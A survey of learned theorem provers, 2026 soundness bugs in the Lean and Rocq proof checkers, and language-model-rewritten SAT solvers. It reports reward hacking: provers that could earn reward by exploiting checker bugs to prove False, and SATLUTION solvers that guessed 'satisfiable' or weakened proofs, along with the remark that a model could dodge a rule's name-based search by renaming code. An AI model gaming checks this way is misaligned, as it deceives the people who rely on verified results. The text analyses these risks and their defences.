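The main loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The share of statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove shrank steadily, and its scores on held-out benchmarks rose. Its searches also became more efficient. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search simulations per problem, which early versions could not match even with far more search.

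For problems that still resist, AlphaProof runs a smaller version of the same loop:

1. A language model writes many variants of the hard problem, such as simplifications and generalisations.
2. AlphaProof, starting from its main trained network, tries to prove or disprove them.
3. The network trains on the results, which adapts it to this kind of problem.
4. The adapted network guides new attempts at the original problem.

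Training on variants is effective but takes a lot of compute. AlphaProof solved 43.7 per cent of past non-geometry IMO problems with 12 TPU-hours of ordinary search per problem. Training on variants raised this to 53.9 per cent with 50 TPU-days per problem and to 58.3 per cent with 500. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the corresponding figures were 39.4, 45.5 and 56.1 per cent. The returns diminished sharply on the IMO problems, but less clearly on the Putnam problems.

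Google DeepMind (2024) announced the best-known result on 25 July 2024, shortly after that year's olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and a Gemini model had suggested hundreds of candidate answers to the problems that asked for one. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong candidates.

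Lean's kernel protects these proofs from errors by the network, as long as the kernel has no exploitable bug and the formal statement matches the intended one. The search can still miss proofs, as it can in Vampire.

### The strongest provers of 2026

The best results now come from general-purpose language models, without any network trained specially for Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts such models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, receives the errors and remaining goals after each edit, and eventually submits the file as a complete proof. If the validator rejects it, the model writes a summary of what worked and what failed, and continues from there. One successful attempt went through 1,123 of these summaries, and another ran for 95 hours.

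With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam competition problems. By September 2026, five other provers had reportedly solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), so the number of problems solved can no longer separate the strongest systems. Moalla and colleagues also report that h1 solved 598 of the problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, at an average cost of about $1.08 each.

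With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO. Moalla and colleagues also gave it 236 statements that a public collection listed as open, and it settled eight of them. The eight included variants of two problems posed by Paul Erdős and a question about whether a certain highly entangled quantum state exists.

They also compared h1 with AlphaProof on 100 research-level problems that mathematicians had already solved informally. AlphaProof had solved 50. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 matched that number with a spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem and solved 64 with a limit of $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

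h1 is a different kind of loop from ENIGMA or AlphaProof. The model's weights stay fixed while it works, and the summaries help only with the problem at hand. In the terms of the first section, the loop produces better solutions and leaves the heuristic as it was. Progress between versions came mostly from outside, when AI companies released better base models, the language models that drive such loops. On 100 advanced algebra problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 in the same loop.

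Researchers disagree about what this means for provers that learn from their own proofs. Moalla and colleagues see a "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's term for the tendency of general methods with more computing power to beat specialised designs. But they also found that the quality of the model's interface to Lean greatly affected both cost and success.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, reply that nobody has compared small, specialised provers with large general models using equal computing power. Few researchers could have done so, because the developers of AlphaProof and the most similar systems did not release their code or data. Kripner and Straka rebuilt this kind of prover from open resources. NanoProof solves 50.8 per cent of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts, well below AlphaProof's 96.3 per cent at its smallest compute budget, but it needed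 less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. The result supports their claim that the approach can work with modest computing power, but does not yet show that it is competitive.

### Do the gains compound?

In ENIGMA, rlCoP, Vampire and AlphaProof, each round improves the heuristic that finds the proofs for the next round, which is the basic condition for compounding. AlphaProof's growing efficiency is the clearest sign of compounding, because when a proof takes fewer simulations, the same chips can produce more training data in a day.

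In rlCoP, learning both a policy and a value also worked better than learning either alone. On a smaller set of 2,003 problems, the best round solved 1,087 with only a learned policy, 856 with only a learned value and 1,235 with both. The policy and value learned together had become better suited to each other, since replacing that policy with the best one from the policy-only runs reduced the total to 1,182, and replacing that value with the best one from the value-only runs reduced it to 1,144.

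Yet the gains in ENIGMA and rlCoP shrank quickly. ENIGMA still had many solvable problems left, since deeper trees solved another 1,644 after the loop had slowed to 286 per round. The learning algorithm, which the loop could not change, was therefore at least part of the limit. Guided Vampire also stopped improving on unseen Isabelle problems after about five rounds, when it was solving little more than half of them. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had trained on only 15,000 of the 276,363 available problems.

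The supply of suitable problems is another limit. A prover that learns from successful proofs learns nothing from a problem it cannot solve and little from one it solves easily. AlphaProof and NanoProof therefore favour problems at the edge of their ability. NanoProof's scheduler gives less weight to theorems that the prover has solved several times in a row, those it has never solved after repeated attempts, and those with a one-step proof, which it cannot shorten. As the prover improves, fewer problems in a fixed collection remain useful.

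AlphaProof's developers added 80 million translated statements to its supply of problems, along with custom variants of hard problems. This postpones the shortage, but the programs that write the new problems are separate from the prover and do not automatically improve when the prover does. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics also requires new ones. Haase found a similar obstacle in AM.

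None of these studies gives an early and a late version of the prover the same new problems and the same learning budget, which would test compounding directly. The poor transfer between libraries suggests a late version of Vampire's network would start such a test at a disadvantage. AlphaProof would be a better candidate, since its gains carried over to benchmarks it had not trained on.

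## The proof checkers: bugs found in Lean and Rocq in 2026

AlphaProof and h1 rely on Lean's kernel to reject invalid proofs. In 2026, people working with AI models found bugs that made both Lean and Rocq accept false theorems.

### Why a small kernel is enough

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so it can be very long. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives two examples. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, and AI wrote it in 11 days. Nobody could carefully read a proof that long, so mathematicians rely on a program to check it.

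Most of that program does not have to be trustworthy. When a user or an AI model writes a tactic, a part of Lean called the elaborator turns it into a proof term, which records every step in a small formal language. The kernel then checks the term and rejects it if a bug in the tactic or a mistake by the model has made it invalid. A false theorem can get through only if something is wrong with the kernel, the axioms it accepts, or the software and hardware that run it.

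People who look for such errors usually try to prove "False", a proposition that should have no proof. A proof of False can be used to prove any other statement. Suppose someone has proved both a statement P and its negation. From P, it follows that "P or Q" holds for any statement Q, such as Fermat's Last Theorem or its negation. Since the negation of P has also been proved, Q follows.

A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to define their own notation and tactics. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that these programs can execute arbitrary code and calls this "terrifying" from a security standpoint. A file that supposedly contains a proof could attack the program that checks it.

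Lean's developers therefore recommend a separate tool, comparator, for proofs that may be dishonest. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes it as a judge (de Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*). It takes two files, one containing the theorem with the proof left blank and the other containing the proposed solution. Comparator checks an exported copy of the proof, so a malicious program in the solution cannot tamper with the kernel during the check.

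### Early finds in Rocq and in Lean's runtime

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel but found some in independent programs that check Lean proofs.

In April another Claude model found a bug in the code underneath Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in more than 105 million test runs.

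It found two bugs outside the code that the proofs covered. One was in an unverified file parser. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A proposed fix for the overflow followed soon afterwards. Lean's kernel also depends on the runtime, so bugs in the runtime can undermine proofs.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Patrick Hulin found the first kernel bug of the summer, a comparatively mild one, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel already rejected definitions and theorems that contained free variables, which are placeholders with nothing to define them, but it lacked the same check for opaque declarations, whose contents other proofs cannot inspect. Comparator was safe from the bug. According to the notes for the release that fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could exploit it only from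 inside the same process as the kernel, where the program already had more direct ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception. Lean's kernel nevertheless accepted Kumar's disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

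The cause was a missing check on inductive types, which define a kind of object by listing the ways to build one. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the conversion dropped any parameter of the surrounding type that was not used to build its objects, so the kernel never checked what the definition supplied for that parameter.

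Lean's ordinary front end does check it, but a file can use metaprogramming to send a definition directly to the kernel. nanoda also checks it, but the older version had an unrelated bug in how it handled extracting a field from a structure. The part of the false proof that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

Comparator alone offered no protection, as Lean's notice of 28 July acknowledges. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have helped, because Bailey's project had fixed its own bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

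It is unclear how the proof came to combine two bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that models had recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug.

Some users proposed restricting metaprogramming so that such attacks would be impossible to write. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from the front end.

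### Further bugs in August

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity, which led to six more fixes. Lean's release notes of 10 August class three of the six as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. Only one of these affected people who used comparator, and nanoda caught all the mistakes.

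OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False:

- **Stored comparisons.** To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and linked them in chains. Its equality test can miss some true equalities, so two expressions could pass through a chain after failing a direct comparison. The answer therefore depended on which comparisons had come before.
- **A test for propositions.** One function answered "not a proposition" to certain malformed expressions when it should have rejected them. The kernel then skipped a check that applied only to propositions.
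- **A counter in the runtime.** Lean counts how many references to an object exist, and the counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's data.

The first of these shows how an optimisation can make a checker unsound. The chains were meant only to speed up the kernel, but they also changed its results.

Lean released repairs for all three flaws on 21 August. The first fix for the second flaw missed another copy of the faulty test, which a further change corrected in the same release. The independent checker nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from the first flaw, and the third flaw did not affect it, but it accepted the false proof based on the second. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean, another independent checker, did not have that bug.

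According to Lean's summary, the three flaws require deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. Mathematicians who write their own proofs have little reason to worry about them, but an AI prover that is rewarded for every accepted proof could earn rewards by exploiting them.

### A contradiction outside the kernel

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's researchers found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. The flaw affected a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For some extreme inputs, the function's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results, so a proof that used both could derive a contradiction.

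Lean allows proofs to rely on the results of compiled code because this is faster, but it records the assumption that the code is correct as an axiom. In this case the kernel worked correctly, since the theorem does follow if the compiled code is right. Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen the extra one, but the editor's ordinary check marks gave no sign that anything was wrong.

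A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and the project adopted it about 90 minutes later. Removing the remaining mismatch between the two versions of the function took five days.

### Does stronger search make checkers less safe?

De Moura warns in his slides that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." If a prover that trains on its own accepted proofs found a general way to prove False, it would appear to solve every problem in its collection, and the next round of training would teach it to use the trick everywhere. Eurisko's heuristic H59 exploited a similar shortcut when it got credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A better search program is also more likely to find such a trick, so a kernel that was safe enough for one generation of provers may not be safe enough for the next.

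But the same ability to search also lets developers find and remove the bugs. The Lean bugs found over the summer are good evidence of this. The people who found them made them public or told the developers, who fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report and added tests to stop it from returning. A kernel is also small enough for repeated attacks to cover much of it, unlike most software.

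The second reading fits the events of 2026 better, but it depends on the finder disclosing the bug and on users installing the fix. Neither happens automatically in a training loop. Its operators would need to notice that the prover's success came from an exploit. They would also need to update their checkers promptly, since a copy of nanoda only a week out of date was vulnerable to Kumar's file.

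### The case for several kernels

To pass several independently written kernels, an exploit needs a bug in each of them or a bug they share. Disagreement between two kernels can also expose bugs that neither would catch alone, according to Lean's slides from June.

Two days after the Collatz repair, Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare has broken down too.

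The August results weaken this objection, since nanoda rejected several exploits that Lean's own kernel accepted. But the developers say those bugs were found by AI models, not through a disagreement between checkers. Kernels are also not always as independent as they look. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel.

Another option is to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that work on verifying that checker had already uncovered one soundness bug. In October, Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, two of them verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude models wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so a programming mistake in the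 kernel cannot make it accept a false theorem. Con-leche also executes 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

The guarantee depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. The compiler and runtime could also contain bugs. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust, so an exploit would probably not work against both versions.

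Rechecking becomes harder as proofs grow, and the largest proofs are also the hardest for people to inspect. De Moura says the current method for external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

### How much belongs in a kernel?

Paulson mainly objects that Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel. He had heard that nested inductive types caused the Collatz bug, and he attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to pattern matching with recursive functions. Isabelle supports similar features, but its developers build them outside the kernel from a few basic principles. If they make a mistake, the kernel rejects the result.

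Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's contrast between the "theft" of postulating what one wants and the "honest toil" of deriving it. He admits that the toil is tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs. He isn't sure why systems like Lean's cannot build these features from a simpler base.

Isabelle and its relatives follow a design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, in which only the kernel's inference rules can create an object of type "theorem". They therefore don't need to store complete proofs, which saves a lot of memory but leaves a second program with nothing to check. Lean's developers accept a more complicated kernel and depend more on outside checks, while Paulson would rather have less to check. One Lean contributor is now working on simpler kernels, which brings Lean somewhat closer to Paulson's preference.

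A smaller kernel would have avoided the Collatz bug, but not the overflow in Lean's runtime. Paulson's "ultimate" option addresses both problems. *Candle* (2025) presents a version of the proof assistant HOL Light whose correctness proof covers the whole system, down to the machine code.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, so someone still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the accompanying paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. It defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This plausible-looking definition is wrong because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

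Someone would soon notice this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the statement had allowed only positive numbers but also restricted n to multiples of 4, it would have a short proof that goes back to Fermat, and Lean would correctly accept it. AlphaProof could use mistranslated problems as training exercises, but a mathematician who wants to rely on a theorem needs the formal statement to match the intended one.

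The post applies this test to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and in some cases the code covered only intermediate results. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. Nobody had yet done the checks systematically for many of the other manuscripts, although Xena gives no reason to expect them to fail.

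An expert can often compare the two statements quickly, but not when the formal version depends on many new definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib before any proof. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 cases that fit no general pattern. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

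According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the list would probably omit a group that exists, and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

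## SAT solvers rewritten by language models

A change to a SAT solver is easier to test than a change to a proof assistant. The checker reads the same formula as the solver, and the formula is only a list of clauses. Someone may have translated the original problem into clauses wrongly, but rewriting the solver cannot make that mistake worse. Researchers have therefore let language models change much more of a solver than the learned guidance in E or Vampire affects. In SATLUTION, the main case below, the models could edit every file.

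### Clause learning and its heuristics

Nearly all strong general-purpose solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), an extension of DPLL that records the reason for each failure. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not p or not r or s) and (not p or not r or not s), and the solver has set p, then q, then r to true.

1. The first clause forces s to be true, and the second clause then fails.
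2. The solver traces the failure back to its causes, p and r. The value of q played no part.
3. It adds the clause (not p or not r), which follows from the other two.
4. It undoes both r and q and returns to the point where only p had a value. There the new clause forces r to be false.

DPLL would have changed only r. If it later tried q = false, it could run into the same failure again.

CDCL leaves several choices to heuristics. The branching heuristic picks the next variable and the value to try first. VSIDS, a common branching heuristic, scores variables by how often they appear in conflicts and reduces old scores over time, so that the solver favors variables involved in recent conflicts.

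A bad early choice can trap a solver for a long time, so a restart heuristic determines when the solver should drop all its current choices and start again. The solver keeps its scores and its most active learned clauses when it restarts, so its earlier work is not wasted (*G-RRM*, 2026).

Learned clauses also accumulate and slow down unit propagation, so a third heuristic selects some for deletion. Many solvers rate a clause by its literal block distance (LBD), the number of separate choices that the values in the clause depended on. Clauses with a low LBD tend to be more useful.

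These heuristics can't produce a wrong answer as long as every learned clause follows from the formula and the original clauses stay in place. But they can make a solver incomplete. A solver that restarted after every failure and deleted everything it had learned could repeat the same failures forever.

Researchers began to automate these choices long before language models could write code, though people still defined what the program could vary. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) cites 2007 work by Frank Hutter and colleagues that automatically tuned the settings of solvers used for verification. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) also lists SATzilla (2008), which picks a solver for each formula from a collection, and SATenstein, which assembles new solvers from parts of old ones. For later work on learned branching, *Learning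 to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) cites a 2019 method that predicts which parts of a formula make it unsatisfiable, a branching rule trained by reinforcement learning in 2020, and NeuroBack (2024), which guides a CDCL solver with a neural network.

### How SATLUTION works

SATLUTION removed most of that restriction. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave it the source code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and let two Claude models combine and rewrite them. At least four of the five descend from Kissat, whose main author is Armin Biere. Biere received an award for open-source code that many competition winners have been based on (University of Freiburg, *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*).

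Each cycle has six steps:

1. **Planning.** One Claude model studies the code and the earlier results, then writes down what to change and why the change should help.
2. **Coding.** Another Claude model edits the solver and logs the changes.
3. **First check.** The system compiles the solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas. A crash or an obviously wrong answer sends the solver back for repair.
4. **Second check.** The solver runs on a larger set of past competition formulas with known answers. Separate programs check each satisfying assignment and each proof of unsatisfiability.
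5. **Benchmark.** The solver gets up to 5,000 seconds on each of the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. A cluster of 800 machines can test two versions at once in about 83 minutes.
6. **Feedback.** The models receive the results, and a new version that beats the current champion replaces it.

An earlier design checked the answers only after the full benchmark had run, so each faulty solver wasted at least an hour and a half. Its false results also distorted the score that guided the next cycle.

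SATLUTION ran for 70 cycles. Scores rose fastest in the first five to ten cycles, when the models could make obvious improvements such as combining the strengths of the five original solvers, and more slowly after that. Around cycle 50 the evolved solver overtook the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 formulas, and it was clearly ahead by cycle 70.

The system discarded the 11 variants that crashed on some of the 400 formulas, the 4 that failed the checks on answers or proofs, and the 9 that were much slower than before.

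Many of the changes that survived let the solver adjust itself while it runs. For example, SATLUTION added a "bandit" to control vivification, a technique that tries to shorten clauses. More vivification helps prove formulas unsatisfiable, but it can slow the search for a satisfying assignment. The bandit is a simple learning rule that tries different amounts of effort and favours those that remove the most literals per clause checked. Other changes added symmetry breaking, which avoids searching equivalent cases separately, and a more compact way to store clauses in memory. Yu and colleagues could not determine how much each change contributed, because the repository had grown by more than 10,000 lines and the changes were tightly entangled.

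The project cost less than $20,000, including $1,938 for the models. The 90,000 processor-hours of testing would have cost an estimated $9,000 to $13,500 at cloud prices.

People contributed more than the word "autonomous" in the paper's title suggests. They wrote the checking and benchmarking programs before the loop began. Yu and colleagues found that the agents often struggled without any human help, so people stepped in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors. In the later stages, people also chose the high-level strategies, and the models implemented them.

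### Results on the 2025 competition formulas

The annual competition provides a held-out test, because every main-track team has to submit 20 formulas that no previous competition has used (SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*). SATLUTION's loop used only solvers and formulas from 2024. Yu and colleagues then ran its three best solvers and the top two solvers from the 2025 competition on that year's formulas.

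| Solver | Solved in the authors' runs | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, best three versions | 347, 345 and 344 | did not enter |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (first place) | 334 | 327 |
| kissat-public (second place) | 331 | 321 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the differences between their counts and the official ones to hardware. The top solvers finished in the same order in their runs as in the official results, and SATLUTION's lead of 13 formulas over the winner was much larger than the winner's lead of three over the runner-up. All three evolved versions beat both the winner and the runner-up, so the result doesn't depend on a single version.

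The paper's description of the 2025 winners as "human-designed" is not quite right. According to Green and colleagues, the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB also used language models to optimise an existing solver, so the comparison with first place is partly between two ways of using such models. Green and colleagues left SATLUTION out of their own tests because its code is closed.

### How PAR-2 can change the ranking

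The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, a penalised running time, so lower is better. Under the 2025 rules in its *Competition Tracks*, a solved formula scores its running time and an unsolved one scores 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. Yu and colleagues average the scores over all formulas, which gives the same ranking as the total.

Their paper describes the penalty in two ways, however. One passage gives the usual factor of two, while another says that each timeout costs 5,000 seconds. The difference could change which solver wins, as in this invented example with three formulas:

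| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 | 100 s | 2,400 s |
| Formula 2 | 1,000 s | 2,400 s |
| Formula 3 | no answer | 4,900 s |
| Average if a timeout costs 10,000 s | 3,700 s | 3,233 s |
| Average if a timeout costs 5,000 s | 2,033 s | 3,233 s |

Solver B wins with the larger penalty because it solves all three formulas, but Solver A wins with the smaller one because it is much faster on the two it solves. The counts of solved formulas in the previous table do not depend on the penalty.

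Yu and colleagues withheld PAR-2 scores from the models until after cycle 33. They feared that a single clear target would lead the models to find odd tricks for winning the competition instead of improving the solver in general. Until then, the main signal was the total number of formulas solved.

While the loop rewarded the total, the models mostly improved performance on unsatisfiable formulas, which were often the bottleneck. Once the loop added PAR-2 and the finer timing figures, they focused on solving satisfiable formulas of medium or high difficulty faster, because this lowered the score most. The models followed the score closely, so the worry about tricks is reasonable. But no matching run gave the models PAR-2 from the start, so it is unclear whether withholding it helped.

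### The human-written rules

SATLUTION began with a set of rules that its developers had written and refined. The rules covered basic SAT techniques, required a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, and banned optimising for individual formulas or combining several solvers into a portfolio.

In an early trial, Yu and colleagues ran 20 cycles without these rules. Seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some solvers stopped early and guessed "satisfiable" from a heuristic, while other edits accidentally weakened the proofs. In the main run, the system discarded 24 variants over 70 cycles. The rules probably account for much of the difference, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

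A solver that guesses "satisfiable" fails the check because it has no satisfying assignment to submit. The checker would therefore have rejected such solvers even without the rules. The rules saved the time that the models would have spent on ideas that could never pass.

The system also added to its own rules. After each cycle, a script searched the results for new kinds of failure and proposed new rules, such as a ban on a programming pattern that had just caused a crash. It also searched the cycle's code for names like "early_termination" and "predictive_sat", which suggest that a solver is guessing. A model could evade that search by choosing a different name, so the rules could not replace the checks on answers.

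### What a checked answer guarantees

A program can check a "satisfiable" answer in a single pass through the formula by substituting the solver's values and confirming that every clause contains at least one true literal.

When SATLUTION's solvers answered "unsatisfiable", they had to produce a proof in a format called DRAT. The proof lists clauses to add and delete, and it ends by adding the empty clause. The checker tests an added clause by assuming that all its entries are false and applying unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from those already present. For the learned clause (not p or not r) above, the checker sets p and r to true, which forces s to be true and makes the second clause false, so the learned clause passes.

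DRAT also permits some clauses that do not follow from the formula, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The checker finds every existing clause that contains the negation of the new clause's first entry. It joins the new clause to the rest of each of these, and every combination must pass the propagation test. If they all pass, any assignment that satisfied the old clauses but not the new one can be made to satisfy them all by flipping that first variable. A clause that starts with a new variable x always passes, because no existing clause contains "not x". Solvers need such steps for techniques like symmetry breaking, which rules out some solutions while preserving at least one.

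Deletions keep the list short, and they are safe because removing a clause can never make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

DRAT proofs do not list the clauses that justify each step, so the checker has to find them. In one of the toolchains that SAT Competition organisers provide, a program called gratgen fills in the missing details, and a second, formally verified program checks the result. A bug in gratgen could cause the second program to reject a valid proof, but not to accept an invalid one.

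A successful check guarantees the solver's answer to one formula but does not show that the solver is correct on others. Yu and colleagues report that no version that passed both checks gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas, which is good evidence of reliability but not a proof of correctness.

Green and colleagues found a bug in a solver that a coding agent had written for formulas about the routing of wires on programmable chips. The solver read long lines of its input in 64-kilobyte pieces, and if a minus sign fell exactly at the end of a piece, the solver lost it and read "not x" as "x". The researchers discovered the bug only when they tried the solver on other kinds of formula. The checker, which reads the original file, rejected the resulting answer. In the same experiment, a bug in an unverified helper program caused six false alarms, in which valid answers were rejected.

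Users lose this protection if they turn checking off. Green and colleagues note that real applications often run solvers without proofs and trust the answers. Proofs take time to write and check. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, describes a version of the group's parallel solver that checked proofs while it ran. That version performed much worse than the group's main entry, though part of the gap may come from a different underlying solver.

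### Do SATLUTION's gains compound?

Each version of SATLUTION's solver inherits the improvements of the one before, so the gains accumulate. But a faster solver does not help find the next improvement, because Claude does not use a SAT solver to write code and the base model stays the same. Although a faster solver reduces the cluster's work, a benchmark round still takes 5,000 seconds if even one of the 400 formulas runs to the time limit.

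The rules are a better candidate, because they affect how the models look for the next change. They resemble the rules that Eurisko wrote to stop itself from replacing AND with OR. Banning a known mistake can save a cycle of more than an hour, which should leave more cycles for useful ideas.

The evidence that the self-written rules helped is weak, however. Yu and colleagues observed that agents with only self-written rules consistently did worse than agents that also had human-written ones. This shows the value of the human-written rules but doesn't measure how much the self-written ones contributed. A direct test would run agents with the first and last sets of rules from the same starting solvers, for the same number of cycles and without human help, then compare the resulting solvers on new formulas. Gains shrank after the first ten cycles, which gives no sign of compounding, and people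 were guiding the models more by then.

Sakana AI used ShinkaEvolve, a language model system, to rewrite how its team translated a programming contest problem into SAT, without changing the solver. The new translation made the team's program up to ten times faster, and the programmers used ideas from it in their later work.

### Editing a few functions or writing a new solver

AutoSAT and AutoModSAT, built by overlapping teams, give the language model much less freedom than SATLUTION does. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the model proposes a change and the system compiles the solver, times it on sample formulas and returns the results to the model.

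AutoSAT, the first of these systems, starts from a simplified CDCL solver and has a language model rewrite up to nine of its heuristic functions. The resulting solvers beat the classic solver MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of 19 problem sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat and its tuned versions on only four.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoModSAT, a system that uses language models to rewrite the heuristics of a solver called ModSAT. ModSAT's seven main heuristics are separate functions, so a model can change one without understanding the rest. One model writes the new function, a second evaluates it and a third repairs errors. The system then tests the result on the user's own kind of problem and keeps it if it is faster. With a budget of 50 requests for each of 11 sets of problems, the system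 lowered PAR-2 by more than 40 per cent relative to ModSAT. It improved on Kissat and another leading solver, CaDiCaL, by more than 30 per cent on average.

One of the functions the model wrote controls restarts. It keeps two running averages of the LBD of learned clauses, one faster to respond to recent changes than the other. When the fast average rises more than 20 per cent above the slow one, the solver seems to be in a bad part of the search, so it restarts completely. When the rise is smaller, it goes back only part of the way. Sun and colleagues warn that the only explanation for thresholds like this is that the model chose them. They also found that the function stores data in a way that would cause problems in a parallel solver, though it did no harm in their tests.

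Sun and colleagues also compared AutoModSAT with versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL tuned for each set of problems, a harder test than comparing it with untuned solvers. AutoModSAT still had the best PAR-2 score on 8 of the 11 sets, but it did much worse than tuned Kissat on the Zamkeller set. Most of Kissat's gain came from turning off two simplification steps that run before the search, and AutoModSAT could not change the corresponding code in ModSAT. A model with access to the whole program, as in SATLUTION, could have tried turning them off.

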